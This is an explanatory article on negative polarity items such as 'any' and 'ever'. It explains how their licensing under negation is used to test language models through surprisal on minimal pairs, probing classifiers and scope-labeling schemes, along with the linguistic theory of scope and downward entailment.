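# Negative polarity items and the scope of negation as tests of language models

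## What are negative polarity items, and how is a language model asked about them?

Negative polarity items (NPIs) are words and phrases like "any" and "ever" that are acceptable only in certain environments, typically under negation. "Sam didn't find any books" is acceptable, but "Sam found any books" is not, even though a listener could guess what it means. Linguists have argued about NPIs since the 1960s. Since 2018, researchers have also used them to study language models, programs that predict words in text, because using an NPI correctly depends on both the structure and the meaning of a sentence.

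The star marks a sentence that native speakers reject, which is a simplification because people's judgments come in degrees. Dobrovie-Sorin, Ihsane and colleagues studied "some" and "someone" in *On the rescuing of some-indefinites* (2025) by having 96 speakers of American English rate sentences from 1 (completely unnatural) to 7 (completely natural). Most work on language models uses only two values, acceptable and unacceptable.

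The pair about Sam comes from *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (Kletz, Candito and Amsili, 2024). The "n't" in "didn't" makes the first sentence acceptable. Linguists call a word or construction that makes an NPI acceptable its licensor, and say that it licenses the NPI. The licensor must also be in the right place. Kletz and colleagues mark "Any book was not found by Sam" as unacceptable, although it contains both "any" and "not".

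### The items and their licensors

Jumelet and Hupkes (2018), in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, worked with "any" and six of its compounds: "anybody", "anyone", "anymore", "anything", "anytime" and "anywhere". Other common English NPIs are "ever", "yet", "either" and "at all". Some NPIs are idioms for a tiny amount or the least possible effort, which linguists call minimizers, such as "lift a finger", "budge an inch", "sleep a wink" and "give a damn". "She lifted a finger" is fine as a description of a hand, but speakers reject it in the idiomatic sense, "she helped a little".

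"Not" is the most familiar licensor, but many others exist, and several contain no negative word. The examples with "ever" below mostly follow the long list in Penka's *Negative and Positive Polarity Items*.

| Licensor | Example |
|---|---|
| "no", "nobody", "never" | Nobody ever called. |
| "few", "at most five" | Few students ever called. |
| "rarely", "seldom", "hardly" | She hardly ever called. |
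| "only" | Only Sam ever called. |
| "without" | He left without ever calling. |
| "doubt", "be surprised" | I doubt that she ever called. |
| comparatives | Things are worse than they ever were. |
| the phrase that "every" introduces | Everyone who ever called got a reply. |
| conditionals | If she ever calls, tell me. |
| questions | Did she ever call? |

Linguists have long disagreed about what these environments have in common. Sentences with "every" show how fine the distinctions are. "Everyone who ever called got a reply" is acceptable, but "*Everyone who got a reply ever called", which has the same words in a different order, is not.

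Not every licensor works for every NPI. "Few" licenses "ever", but Sailer (2021), in *Minimizer negative polarity items in non-negative contexts*, marks "Few students lifted a finger to help" as unacceptable, while accepting the same idiom after "didn't" and "no one". Questions license "ever", as in "Does she ever drink milk?", but not "either"; Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMPPI*, a collection of test sentences in 33 languages, mark "Does she drink milk either?" as unacceptable. Sometimes the combination is acceptable but changes the tone. "Did Bill help you with anything?" is a neutral question, but "Did Bill lift a finger to help you?" suggests that he did not, as Penka observes. An experimenter therefore has to choose the NPI and the licensor together, because a model that gives "lift a finger" a low probability after "few students" is behaving as English speakers do.

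### "Some", and the other "any"

"Some" shows roughly the reverse pattern. It is a positive polarity item (PPI), a word that speakers do not normally interpret under a negation in its own clause. "I didn't call somebody" is grammatical, but on Penka's account it means that there is somebody the speaker did not call, and it cannot mean that the speaker called nobody. Speakers can interpret a PPI under a negation further away. Szabolcsi (2002), in *Positive Polarity*, accepts "I don't think that John called someone" with "someone" interpreted under the "not" of the higher clause.

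The strictness of the restriction depends partly on stress, and linguists describe the facts differently. Israel (1999), in *Some and the pragmatics of indefinite construal*, separates the full word "some" from a reduced form, spelled "sm", that merely introduces a quantity of something ("There were sm lemurs sitting in the library"). But he still holds that "some" in a negative sentence either sounds wrong or falls outside the scope of the negation, so that "I didn't read some books" can only be about particular unread books. Jumelet and Hupkes, following the linguist Anastasia Giannakidou, instead treat unstressed "some" as an ordinary indefinite article like "a". Read this way, "Bill did not buy some books" can correctly mean that he bought none.

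Szabolcsi identifies two situations in which "something" can be read under negation. One is an emphatic denial of what somebody has just said, as in "Wrong! He DID NOT find something." The other is a contrast in which the negation is stressed and "something" is not. After a remark that the red button will make something appear, a speaker can add that "if you press the blue button you WON'T see something". To remove the effect of denial, she uses the sentence to answer a question. In her judgment, "Because he didn't find something", as an answer to why John looked so disappointed, cannot mean that he found nothing.

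"Sam didn't find some books" is much less clearly an error than "*Sam found any books". So in experiments, a model that assigns "some" a fair probability after "Sam didn't find" may only be reflecting a reading that many speakers allow.

In "Pick any card", "any" needs no negation and means something close to "every", since whichever card you pick will do. Linguists call this free-choice "any" and do not count it as an NPI. It occurs in commands, with verbs such as "may" and "could", and in general statements such as Israel's "Any lemur enjoys a good swim". Some sentences permit both uses. Israel's "No lemur drinks any whiskey" can mean either that lemurs drink no whiskey at all or that they drink it but are particular about which. Penka notes the long-standing question of whether English has two words "any" or one word with two uses.

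Free-choice "any" can spoil a test sentence without the experimenter noticing. Deleting "not" from "You may not take any card" leaves "You may take any card", which is acceptable. Deleting the negation from "Sam didn't find any books" does produce an unacceptable sentence, because a report of one past event doesn't allow free-choice "any".

### Word probabilities

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not. Researchers construct these pairs by deleting a "not", by replacing "nobody" with "everybody" or "few" with "some", or by turning a question into a statement, as when Güven and colleagues pair "Have you sent this to congress yet?" with "*You have sent this to congress yet." The pairing keeps everything else the same. A sentence about lemurs may be improbable merely because people seldom write about lemurs, but that affects both members of the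 pair alike.

A language model can take part in such a test because it assigns a probability to each word it might meet in a given context. After "Sam didn't find", for instance, it assigns some probability to "any", some to "the", some to "his", and so on through its vocabulary. Researchers usually convert these probabilities into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word in its context:

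surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

Surprisal calculated with a base-2 logarithm is measured in bits, and each extra bit means that the model gave the word half the probability. Suppose a model gives "any" a probability of 1/8 after "Sam didn't find" and 1/1024 after "Sam found". The surprisals are 3 and 10 bits, and the 7-bit difference means that "any" is 128 times as probable after the negation.

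Surprisals add up, so the sum over all the words measures the probability of a whole sentence. Dividing the sum by the number of words gives an average, and raising 2 to that average gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 16 corresponds to a model that is, on average, as uncertain at each word as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely words. Continuing the invented example:

| Sentence | Surprisal of each word, in bits | Sum | Average | Perplexity |
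|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam didn't find any books | 6, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| *Sam found any books | 6, 4, 10, 4 | 24 | 6 | 64 |

Güven and colleagues count a pair as correct when the acceptable sentence has the lower perplexity, as it does here. Dividing by length can change the result, because removing a negation usually shortens the sentence and leaves fewer surprisals to add. If "any" in the starred sentence had a surprisal of only 4 bits, that sentence's total would be 18 bits, making it the more probable of the two. But its average would be 4.5 bits and its perplexity about 23, so the acceptable sentence would still have the lower perplexity and the model would pass.

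A second choice is which words to score. A score for the whole sentence includes words unrelated to the NPI, which may also become more or less likely when the "not" is removed. Jumelet and Hupkes compute perplexity only up to and including the NPI, and they also look at the NPI alone, as in the probability of "any" given "Bill did not buy". As a check, they also replace "any" with "some" in both sentences of the pair. Comparing the resulting four sentences shows how much of a change in score comes from removing the "not" and how much from the NPI.

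Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. BERT, a model from Google, divides "don't" into three tokens, while RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, divides it into two. When a word is split, its surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

### Left-to-right and masked models

GPT-2 and Llama are left-to-right models, which compute the probability of each word from the words before it. Most of the LSTMs, the older models in this literature, are also left-to-right. They process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. BERT and RoBERTa are masked models, which are trained to fill gaps in text using the words on both sides. Given "Sam didn't find ___ books", a masked model uses both "Sam didn't find" and "books" to assign probabilities to "any", "some" and every other candidate.

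For a left-to-right model, it matters whether the licensor comes before the NPI. In English it usually does, so the surprisal at "any" reflects whether it is missing. In Turkish the licensor usually comes after the NPI. Güven and colleagues include the pair "Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı" ("Ahmet didn't do anything") and "*Ahmet hiçbir şey yaptı", where the negation in the first sentence is part of the final verb. A left-to-right model has processed the same words in both sentences when it reaches "hiçbir şey", the counterpart of "anything", so its surprisal there must be the same, and any difference has to appear at the verb.

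Masked models have a different limitation. They give the probability of a word in a gap, but they don't directly give the probability of a whole sentence. Researchers can hide each word in turn and add up the results, but this substitute score does not correspond to the probability that a left-to-right model gives.

### Vectors and probes

Before assigning probabilities, a model converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and revises that vector through a series of layers. A word's contextual representation is the vector the model computes for it in a particular sentence, so "find" has one vector in "Sam didn't find any books" and another in "Sam will find the books". Older methods such as GloVe gave each word the same vector in every sentence.

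Nobody can tell by looking at such a list of numbers whether it reflects a nearby "not", so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's contextual representations. Some papers call it a diagnostic classifier. Researchers collect sentences for which they know the right answer, run them through the model, keep the vectors, and train the probe to predict the answer from a vector. Training the probe does not change the model. They then measure how often the probe is right on sentences outside its training data.

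Kletz and colleagues took 40,000 sentences with exactly one "not" and 40,000 with none. They picked one word at random from each sentence and trained a probe to decide from that word's vector alone whether the sentence contained "not". They excluded "not" itself, and also auxiliary verbs such as "did", which can combine with "not" to form "didn't" and would have made the task too easy. In "She did not leave", only "She" and "leave" were eligible. Since half the sentences contained "not", guessing would be right half the time.

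The experiment used BERT and RoBERTa, which are masked models, so the vector of any word can reflect any other word in the sentence. Part of the experiment would make no sense with a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, which computes the vector for "She" only from "She" and the words before it. That vector cannot carry any trace of a "not" that comes later.

A probe may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. Some words occur near negations more often than others, and a classifier can exploit that pattern from the word alone. Jumelet and Hupkes therefore trained a second probe on sums of fixed GloVe vectors and counted only the contextual vectors' advantage over it in the model's favor. Even a large advantage shows only that the contextual vectors contain information about the negation. The model may still not use that information when it assigns probabilities to "any"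 and "some".

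## Which parts of a sentence fall within the scope of "not"?

"Not" permits an NPI in only some positions of a sentence. Which positions those are depends on how much of the sentence "not" negates, and sometimes it negates very little.

In "She did not call", "not" applies to the whole clause, so the sentence is true exactly when "She called" is false. Linguists call this sentential negation. In "She called not long ago", "not" applies only to "long ago", so the sentence still means that she called. This constituent negation leaves the rest of the clause positive and does not license an NPI there, so "*She called anyone not long ago" is ungrammatical, just like "*She called anyone".

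In 1964, the linguist Edward Klima proposed a set of tests for sentential negation. Each test involves adding something to the sentence and judging the result. Touratier (2008) gives Klima's definition in French in *« Négation de phrase » vs « Négation de constituant »*.

| Continuation | After "She did not call" | After "She called not long ago" |
|---|---|---|
| ..., did she? | acceptable | unacceptable |
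| ..., and he didn't call either | acceptable | unacceptable |
| ..., not even on Sunday | acceptable | unacceptable |
| ..., and neither did he | acceptable | unacceptable |

Klima counted a clause as sentential negation if it accepts the positive tag, the "either" clause and the "not even" phrase. He used "neither" to divide sentential negation into a strong and a weak kind.

Den Dikken (2019), in *‘Not’: Not Non-projecting*, limits the tag test to tags that request confirmation. This excludes "So she called, did she?", which is grammatical but sarcastic. He also uses the afterthought "I don't think" as a test, since it can follow "She did not call" but not "She called".

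Even then, the tests do not always match the meaning. "Nothing happened" takes the tag "did it?", but "They said nothing" takes "didn't they?", although both sentences are denials. "John seldom drives a car" takes "does he?", although John does sometimes drive. Den Dikken concludes that tags depend on whether a negative element occupies a particular position in the clause's structure, not on whether the clause has a negative meaning. Brasoveanu, De Clercq and colleagues (2014) treat negativity as a matter of degree. They take a sentence to be more negative the more closely its tags resemble those of a plain negative sentence.

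These complications mostly disappear when "not" follows an auxiliary verb, as in "did not call", because the tests and the meaning agree there. Kletz and colleagues study only "not" and "n't" as modifiers of a verb. They chose "not" because it is the most frequent negative word, accounting for 57% of all occurrences, compared with 21% for "no".

### Negation scope and licensing scope

The negation scope is the part of a sentence whose content the negation reverses. In "Sam did not find the book on Monday, and he was annoyed", the negation reverses the claim that Sam found the book on Monday but does not affect the claim that he was annoyed. The scope covers the whole first clause, including the subject, "Sam". The sentence leaves open which part of the claim is false, since somebody else may have found the book, or Sam may have found it on Tuesday.

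The licensing scope of "not" is the part of the sentence in which it permits an NPI. It excludes the subject, which is why "*Any book was not found by Sam" is unacceptable. Kletz and colleagues give the example "*Anyone is not going to the party". Adding a second NPI where "not" does permit one leaves the sentence just as unacceptable, as in "*Anyone is not going anywhere".

The usual explanation relies on the sentence's structure, which linguists draw as a tree. The tree below follows one by Hoeksema in *Negative Polarity Items*, with words added. S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and V for verb.

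```
                 S
         ________|________
        NP                VP
        |          _______|_______
       Sam        did             VP
                           _______|_______
                          not             VP
                                   _______|_______
                                  V               NP
                                  |               |
                                 find         any books
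```

Two nodes are sisters if they hang directly from the same node. A node c-commands its sister and everything inside its sister. The sister of "not" is the lowest VP, "find any books", so "not" c-commands "find", "any" and "books". It does not c-command "Sam", which is elsewhere in the tree. If an NPI needs a licensor that c-commands it, "any books" is acceptable as the object. "*Any book was not found by Sam" is unacceptable under the same condition, because "any book" is where "Sam" was in the tree and "not" does not c-command that position.

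Hoeksema lists evidence that a licensor must c-command the NPI, not just come before it. In "*That nobody trusts him bothered any of us", "nobody" comes before "any", but it sits inside a subordinate clause and c-commands nothing outside that clause. C-command also explains why moving an NPI to the front of a sentence can make the sentence unacceptable. "Nobody mentioned any problems" is acceptable, but "*Any problems, nobody mentioned" is not.

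Klima introduced the idea behind c-command, although he defined it in the opposite direction. Hoeksema points out that Klima did not use it to explain why subjects and objects differ. Klima instead proposed that negation has to combine with the leftmost indefinite phrase in the clause, so English speakers say "None of us slept" rather than "*Any of us did not sleep". Linguists have since abandoned this kind of rule, and Hoeksema thinks they did so too hastily.

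### Two schemes for labeling words

To use these ideas in an experiment, researchers have to label each word. Jumelet and Hupkes use five labels: words before the licensing scope, the licensor, words inside the scope, the NPI, and words after the scope. One of their examples is "The man that died didn't have any relatives, but he died peacefully". Everything up to and including "did" comes before the scope, and "n't" is the licensor. "Have" and "relatives" are inside the scope, "any" is the NPI, and the words from "but" onward come after the scope.

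Kletz and colleagues distinguish the licensing scope from the negation scope, which gives them four zones:

- PRE contains the words before both scopes.
- PRE-IN contains the words that are inside the negation scope but to the left of the licensing scope.
- IN contains the words inside both scopes.
- POST contains the words after both scopes.

The four zones exclude "not" and any auxiliary before it, and the NPI has no label of its own. The main advantage is that the subject of the negated verb has its own zone, whereas Jumelet and Hupkes give it the same label as words from an earlier clause that the negation does not affect.

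The difference is visible in "The report says the guards did not see anyone, but it is wrong".

| Words | Jumelet and Hupkes | Kletz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The, report, says | before | PRE |
| the, guards | before | PRE-IN |
| did | before | grouped with "not" |
| not | licensor | "not" |
| see | inside | IN |
| anyone | NPI | IN |
| but, it, is, wrong | after | POST |

The negation reverses the claim that the guards saw someone, so "the guards" is in its scope. "The report says" is outside the scope because the sentence does not deny that the report contains this claim. "It is wrong" is also outside the scope.

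One can test where an NPI is possible by replacing "anyone" with "her" and moving the NPI "ever" through the sentence. "Ever" is useful here because, unlike "any", it has no free-choice use that could make the sentence acceptable where an NPI is not possible. As a control, "often" shows that each position can hold an adverb.

| Zone | With "often" | With "ever" |
|---|---|---|
| PRE | The report often says the guards did not see her, but it is wrong. | *The report ever says the guards did not see her, but it is wrong. |
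| PRE-IN | The report says the guards often did not see her, but it is wrong. | *The report says the guards ever did not see her, but it is wrong. |
| IN | The report says the guards did not often see her, but it is wrong. | The report says the guards did not ever see her, but it is wrong. |
| POST | The report says the guards did not see her, but it is often wrong. | *The report says the guards did not see her, but it is ever wrong. |

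"Ever" is acceptable only in the IN position. "Any" is likewise unacceptable in the subject of a negated clause, as in "*The report says any of the guards did not see her".

### Finding the zones automatically

Both teams used parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, because labeling tens of thousands of sentences by hand would take far too long. Jumelet and Hupkes began with 11.2 million parsed sentences from Google Books and selected those that contained "any" or one of its compounds together with "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody". They then searched their parse trees for six configurations in which the licensor is next to a phrase containing the NPI.

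In the most common configuration, a verb phrase follows "n't" or "not", as in "He didn't [have any trouble going along]". The phrase in brackets is the licensing scope. Other configurations cover modal verbs such as "could", forms of "be" ("There wasn't [any doubt]"), and "not" before an infinitive. The search produced 112,299 sentences, about 1% of the corpus. In 47.2% of them, the NPI was two positions from the licensor, as "any" is from "not" in "did not find any books". Such a corpus therefore contains mostly simple cases, with few long distances between the two words.

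Kletz and colleagues adapted the configurations that involve "not" and applied them to the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of speech and writing. One parser gave them the phrase after "not", and so the licensing scope. For the negation scope they used a different kind of parser, which links each word to the word it depends on. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Find the word that "not" depends on, which is usually the negated verb.
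2. Collect the words that depend on that verb, directly or through other words.
3. Leave out conjoined clauses, parenthetical clauses, and small words such as a "that" introducing the clause.

In the sentence about the guards, "not", "guards", "did" and "anyone" all depend on "see". "Says" is above "see" in the structure, so the procedure never reaches it. "Wrong" belongs to a conjoined clause, which the procedure would leave out even if the parser mistakenly linked it to "see". The collected words to the left of "not" and its auxiliary make up the PRE-IN zone.

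The corpus has about 143,000 sentences with both "not" and an NPI. Kletz and colleagues kept the roughly one quarter that fit their configurations, about 34,400 sentences, as a test set. They used it to test whether a model's vectors for words in different zones carry different information about the negation.

### NPIs inside the subject

The zones would be a complete guide if no NPI ever appeared in PRE-IN. But Kletz and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, "Examples with any relevance to that issue didn't come up in the discussion". Here "any" is part of a phrase that describes the examples, and does not introduce the subject as a whole. Linguists call such an NPI embedded. Hoeksema discusses a similar contrast, which the linguist Marcia Linebarger had noticed:

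- *Anybody didn't come.
- A doctor who knew anything about acupuncture was not available.

Changing "a doctor" to "any doctor" in the second sentence makes it unacceptable again.

Whether "anything" can appear in a subject before "not" seems to depend on how speakers interpret the subject. "A doctor who knew anything about acupuncture was not available" naturally means that no such doctor was available, so the negation applies to "a doctor" even though "not" comes later. Linguists call this an inverse scope reading. Replacing "available" with "intelligent" removes this reading, because the sentence can then only be about a particular doctor. This is why "*A doctor who knew anything about acupuncture was not intelligent" is unacceptable.

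Linguists have proposed several explanations for why "any" at the start of a subject cannot have this reading. De Swart (1998), in *Licensing of Negative Polarity Items Under Inverse Scope*, holds that c-command is in general sufficient to license an NPI but not necessary. An NPI may precede its licensor if speakers can still interpret it under the negation, which they can do only if the sentence conveys some positive information. In her view, a sentence with an embedded "any" can meet this condition, unlike one with a bare "any". Den Dikken argues instead that subjects usually name what the sentence is about, and that speakers interpret such topics outside the negation. A subject that is not a topic can contain an NPI. Hoeksema's explanation is that "any" tends to take scope over a later negation, but cannot do so from deep inside a larger phrase.

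Nobody has given an exact rule for which predicates allow the inverse reading. One proposal is that the predicate must describe a temporary state, like "available" but unlike "intelligent". Hoeksema shows that this fails in both directions. "Exist" does not describe a temporary state, yet "A good solution to any of these problems does not exist" is acceptable. Lying on the floor is temporary, but speakers reject a sentence saying that a yogi "that had any interest in philosophy" was not lying there.

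Kletz and colleagues checked how much these exceptions matter in practice by counting "any" and its compounds in the sentences that matched their configurations.

| Sentences | Number |
|---|---|
| All matching sentences | 45,157 |
| With an any-word in IN | 35,938 |
| With an any-word in PRE-IN | 711 |
| With an any-word in both zones | 58 |

Any-words are about fifty times as common in IN as in PRE-IN, and most of the 711 are not exceptions. The team inspected 250 examples from each zone. In PRE-IN, fewer than 3% were sentences like the one about relevance. In almost all the others, the parser had made a mistake, something other than the "not" in question had licensed the NPI, or "any" was the free-choice word. In IN, the "not" in question licensed an NPI in 92% of the examples.

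If the inspected sample is typical, the corpus contains only about 20 true exceptions of this kind, few enough for Kletz and colleagues to ignore when comparing average results across zones. But a rare construction can still be acceptable, so a model that gives a fair probability to "any" in "Examples with any relevance" is not making a mistake.

### Because-clauses

A sentence can also be ambiguous between two negation scopes. "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there", an example from Kletz and colleagues, can mean that Kim stayed away because of Bob, in which case the negation covers only "Kim went to the party". It can also mean that Kim went, but for some other reason, and then the negation covers the because-clause as well.

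Linebarger (1987), in *Negative Polarity and Grammatical Representation*, showed that NPIs can separate the two readings. She starts from "He didn't move because he was pushed". This can mean either that the push kept him still or that he moved for some reason other than the push. Each of the following changes removes one of the readings:

| Sentence | Remaining reading |
|---|---|
| He didn't move because he was pushed, did he? | He moved, but not because of a push. |
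| He didn't move because he was pushed, but because he fell. | He moved, but not because of a push. |
| He didn't move because anyone pushed him. | He moved, but not because of a push. |
| He didn't budge an inch because he was pushed. | He stayed still because of a push. |

An NPI in the because-clause and an NPI in the main clause therefore require opposite readings, so a sentence with both, such as "*He didn't budge an inch because anyone pushed him", is unacceptable.

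This is a problem for any account based only on c-command. "Not" c-commands "budge an inch" on both readings, and no word stands between them, yet the idiom is possible on only one. Linebarger argues that the readings do not correspond to different attachments of the because-clause, in which case even a good parser could not tell them apart. Kletz and colleagues' procedure cannot separate them either. The because-clause depends on the negated verb and is not among the things they leave out, so it counts as part of the negation scope whatever the writer meant.

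Even on the right reading, an NPI is not always acceptable. Linebarger accepts "Grass isn't green because it has any green paint in it" but rejects "*Grass isn't green because it has any chlorophyl", which has the same structure. On her account, "any" in a because-clause is acceptable only if the speaker means to suggest that the clause is false, and grass does have chlorophyll but no green paint. The choice of NPI matters too. Israel (1995) accepts "Zelda didn't fall asleep because she drank any vodka", but finds the sentence odd when "a drop of vodka" replaces "any vodka".

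### Negation in a higher clause

In "I don't think he has any", "not" is in the main clause and the NPI "any" is in the embedded clause. The sentence usually means that the speaker thinks he has none, as if "not" belonged with "has". Linguists call this neg-raising. It occurs with "think", "believe" and some other verbs, but not with "say", since "I didn't say he left" does not mean "I said he didn't leave". The tag test gives a similar result, since a speaker can follow "I don't think he has any" with "does he?", the same positive tag that follows "He doesn't have any".

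Linguists dispute whether the negation starts out in the lower clause and moves up. Collins and Postal (2017) defend a movement analysis in *Interclausal NEG Raising and the Scope of Negation*. They replaced their earlier version of it because it conflicted with the evidence about scope from Klima's tests and some newer ones.

Some NPIs can appear in a lower clause without neg-raising. Linebarger accepts "I didn't say that there was any food in the refrigerator". But she finds the sentence significantly worse with "add" in place of "say", and says she has no account that predicts the difference.

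Other NPIs are stricter. The auxiliary "need" in "You need say no more" is an NPI, and it is one that can come before its licensor. According to Hoeksema, what it requires is a negation in its own clause, or else a higher one with neg-raising. "I don't think you need tell Fred" is therefore acceptable, but "*I didn't say you need tell Fred" is not. "Anymore" has much the same requirement, while "ever" does not:

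- I don't think this is Kansas anymore.
- *They don't have a player who can slam-dunk anymore.
- They don't have a player who has ever made it to the play-offs.

The starred sentence is unacceptable if "anymore" modifies "can slam-dunk", but acceptable if the sentence means that the team no longer has such a player.

In all three sentences the NPI comes after "not" and inside the phrase that "not" c-commands. A scheme based on the parse tree therefore assigns it to IN each time, which is correct for "ever" but too permissive for "anymore". The scheme correctly treats the subject of the lower clause differently from the subject of the negated verb. "I don't think anyone called" is acceptable because "not" c-commands all of "anyone called".

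### An intervening "every"

An NPI can be close to "not" and in the same clause and still be unacceptable because of another word in the sentence. Linebarger compares these two:

- John didn't give a red cent to charity.
- *John didn't give a red cent to every charity.

The second sentence is unacceptable if it means that John gave money to some charities but not to all. Some speakers accept it with the meaning that every charity got nothing from him, a reading Linebarger sets aside.

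With "any" the effect is more subtle, because the sentence remains acceptable but loses a reading. "She didn't wear earrings to every party" can mean that she went to some parties without earrings. "She didn't wear any earrings to every party" cannot mean this. It can mean only that there were no earrings that she wore to all of the parties. In logical notation, with x for earrings and y for parties, the two meanings are:

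- Possible with "any": NOT ∃x ∀y (she wore x to y)
- Impossible with "any": NOT ∀y ∃x (she wore x to y)

The symbol ∃x means "there is an x such that" and corresponds to "any". The symbol ∀y means "for every y" and corresponds to "every". In the impossible meaning, "every" comes between the negation and "any".

Linebarger turned this observation into a general condition, the immediate scope constraint. An NPI must be in the proposition that the negation applies to, and no other logical element may come between the negation and the NPI. She counts "because" as such an element, so the constraint rules out the reading of the budging sentence in which the negation applies to a causal claim and the budging is only one part of that claim. Some NPIs inside a because-clause are acceptable even though they break the constraint. Linebarger explains them by the negative suggestion they carry, as with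 the green paint.

The constraint applies to the order of elements in the sentence's meaning, which can differ from the word order. "*John didn't give a red cent to every charity" is unacceptable even though "every" comes after the idiom and only the verb separates the idiom from "not". Linebarger's dissertation, *The Grammar of Negative Polarity*, therefore argues that the constraint has to apply to logical form, a representation of the sentence that makes the relative scope of its parts explicit. A bumper sticker in her 1987 article uses the constraint for a joke. It begins "I don't give a damn about the whole state of Maryland", which sounds as if the driver cares about none of it. The driver then claims to be "from the Eastern Shore", a part of Maryland, so readers have to go back and try the meaning that the constraint forbids.

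Only some logical words make a sentence unacceptable when they come between "not" and an NPI. Klapheke and Davidson contrast the acceptable "The professor didn't give some students any homework" with the unacceptable "*The professor didn't give every student any homework". Similarly, "I don't care about John or give a damn about Mary" is acceptable, but it becomes unacceptable if "and" replaces "or". Another NPI can usually come between "not" and an NPI, as in Linebarger's example "He hasn't ever budged an inch for anyone".

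The zones don't show any of this. A parser that looks for the verb phrase after "not" will place "a red cent" in IN in both "John did not give a red cent to charity" and "John did not give a red cent to every charity". If a model gave the idiom a low score in the second sentence, an experimenter who relied on the zones alone would count that as an error, even though English speakers also reject the idiom there.

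## Why does negation license "any"?

The position of an NPI explains only part of the pattern. "Few", "doubt", "if" and "only" license "ever", while "many", "believe" and "some" do not, so linguists have looked for a property of meaning that the licensors share. Finding it would still not explain why English has a word like "any", which seems to add little beyond what "a" or "some" would, and which speakers reject in places where it would make sense. For example, Barker (2017), in *Negative Polarity as Scope Marking*, points out that "*Ann saw anyone" could mean that Ann saw someone.

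### Downward entailment

Gilles Fauconnier observed in 1975 that negation reverses the direction of inferences along a scale. If Sam gave ten dollars, he gave at least a cent, so "Sam gave a cent" is nearly the weakest claim about his generosity. But if Sam didn't give a cent, he didn't give ten dollars either, so under negation, naming the smallest amount makes the strongest claim. Israel uses this reversal to explain minimizers, since a speaker can be emphatic by naming a tiny quantity only where the scale is reversed. Conditionals and comparatives also reverse the scale.

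William Ladusaw's 1979 dissertation extended the idea from scales of quantity to general and specific terms of every kind. An environment is downward entailing if a speaker can replace a general term in it with a more specific one without loss of truth. Barker gives the definition in a form that is easy to test. Let C[ ] be a sentence with a gap in it. Then:

C[ ] is downward entailing if, whenever every P is a Q, C[Q] entails C[P].

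Every novel is a book, so P can be "novel" and Q can be "book". "Sam didn't buy a book" entails "Sam didn't buy a novel", so the gap in "Sam didn't buy a ___" is downward entailing. Without negation, the inference goes from the specific term to the general one. "Sam bought a novel" entails "Sam bought a book", but not vice versa, so the gap in "Sam bought a ___" is upward entailing. Ladusaw proposed that NPIs are acceptable only in downward-entailing environments.

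| Sentence with "book" | Does it entail the same sentence with "novel"? | With an NPI |
|---|---|---|
| Sam didn't buy a book. | yes | Sam didn't buy any book. |
| I doubt that Sam bought a book. | yes | I doubt that Sam bought any book. |
| Few students bought a book. | yes | Few students bought any book. |
| Everyone who bought a book got a discount. | yes | Everyone who bought any book got a discount. |
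| Everyone who got a discount bought a book. | no | *Everyone who got a discount bought any book. |
| Sam bought a book. | no | *Sam bought any book. |

The two sentences with "everyone" are the best evidence for the proposal. Neither contains a negative word, and "every" licenses an NPI in the phrase it introduces but not in the rest of the sentence. A list of licensors would have to include this difference as a separate fact, while Ladusaw's condition predicts it from the meaning of "every" alone.

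### "Only" and Strawson entailment

"Only Ann bought any books" is acceptable, but the environment fails the test for downward entailment. Suppose Ann bought a biography and nobody else bought anything. Then "Only Ann bought a book" is true, but "Only Ann bought a novel" is not, since Ann didn't buy a novel.

Kai von Fintel's repair, published in 1999, starts from the observation that the inference fails for a particular reason. "Only Ann bought a novel" presupposes that Ann bought a novel, meaning that a speaker takes this for granted and asserts only that nobody else did. Von Fintel therefore proposed a weaker relation, named after the philosopher P. F. Strawson:

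A Strawson-entails B if B is true whenever A is true and the presuppositions of B hold.

The example's missing presupposition is that Ann bought a novel. If that holds and only Ann bought a book, then nobody else bought a novel, and "Only Ann bought a novel" must be true. "Only" is therefore Strawson downward entailing, and so are some superlatives. "Ann is the smartest girl in my school" entails that she is the smartest girl in my class, provided that she is in my class, and "ever" is acceptable in "the smartest girl I ever met".

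The repair does not cover every case. Barker gives the example "I bought the cheapest laptop with any reviews". The cheapest laptop with reviews may not be the cheapest one with positive reviews, so buying the first does not entail buying the second, even if both exist. Similarly, "Most students left" does not entail "Most tall students left", yet "Most students with any amount of money left" is acceptable.

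Numbers are harder still. Linebarger claimed that "exactly" licenses NPIs only with small numbers, so that "Exactly 4 people have ever read my dissertation" is fine but the same sentence with 4,000 is odd. Barker shows that a large number also works if the context makes it surprisingly small, for instance when a department discovers that "exactly 712" of its economics majors have ever taken a course at the business school. Laurence Horn's explanation is that NPIs depend on the part of the meaning that is the speaker's main point. "Only four" always emphasizes that there are no more than four, but "exactly four" does so only in some conversations, so it may be impossible to tell from a sentence out of context whether "ever" is acceptable.

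Some environments also pass the test but don't license NPIs. "Zero or more students read a book" is always true, as is the same sentence with "novel", so the first trivially entails the second, but "*Zero or more students read anything" is unacceptable. Giannakidou objected in 2002 that von Fintel's weaker relation makes this problem worse, citing sentences like "*It was John who talked to anybody". If it was John who talked to a student, and somebody talked to a tall student, then it was John who talked to a tall student, so the environment is Strawson downward entailing.

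These environments are also upward entailing, at least if their presuppositions are assumed to be true. One response is to require that an environment be downward entailing and not also upward entailing. Several linguists have instead dropped the downward entailment requirement, so that an NPI needs only an environment that is not upward entailing. This allows NPIs in environments created by "most", conditionals and "exactly", which support neither upward nor downward inferences.

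### Nonveridicality

Questions are a different problem for Ladusaw's account. "Did she ever call?" is acceptable, but a question is neither true nor false, so we cannot directly test whether replacing a word preserves its truth.

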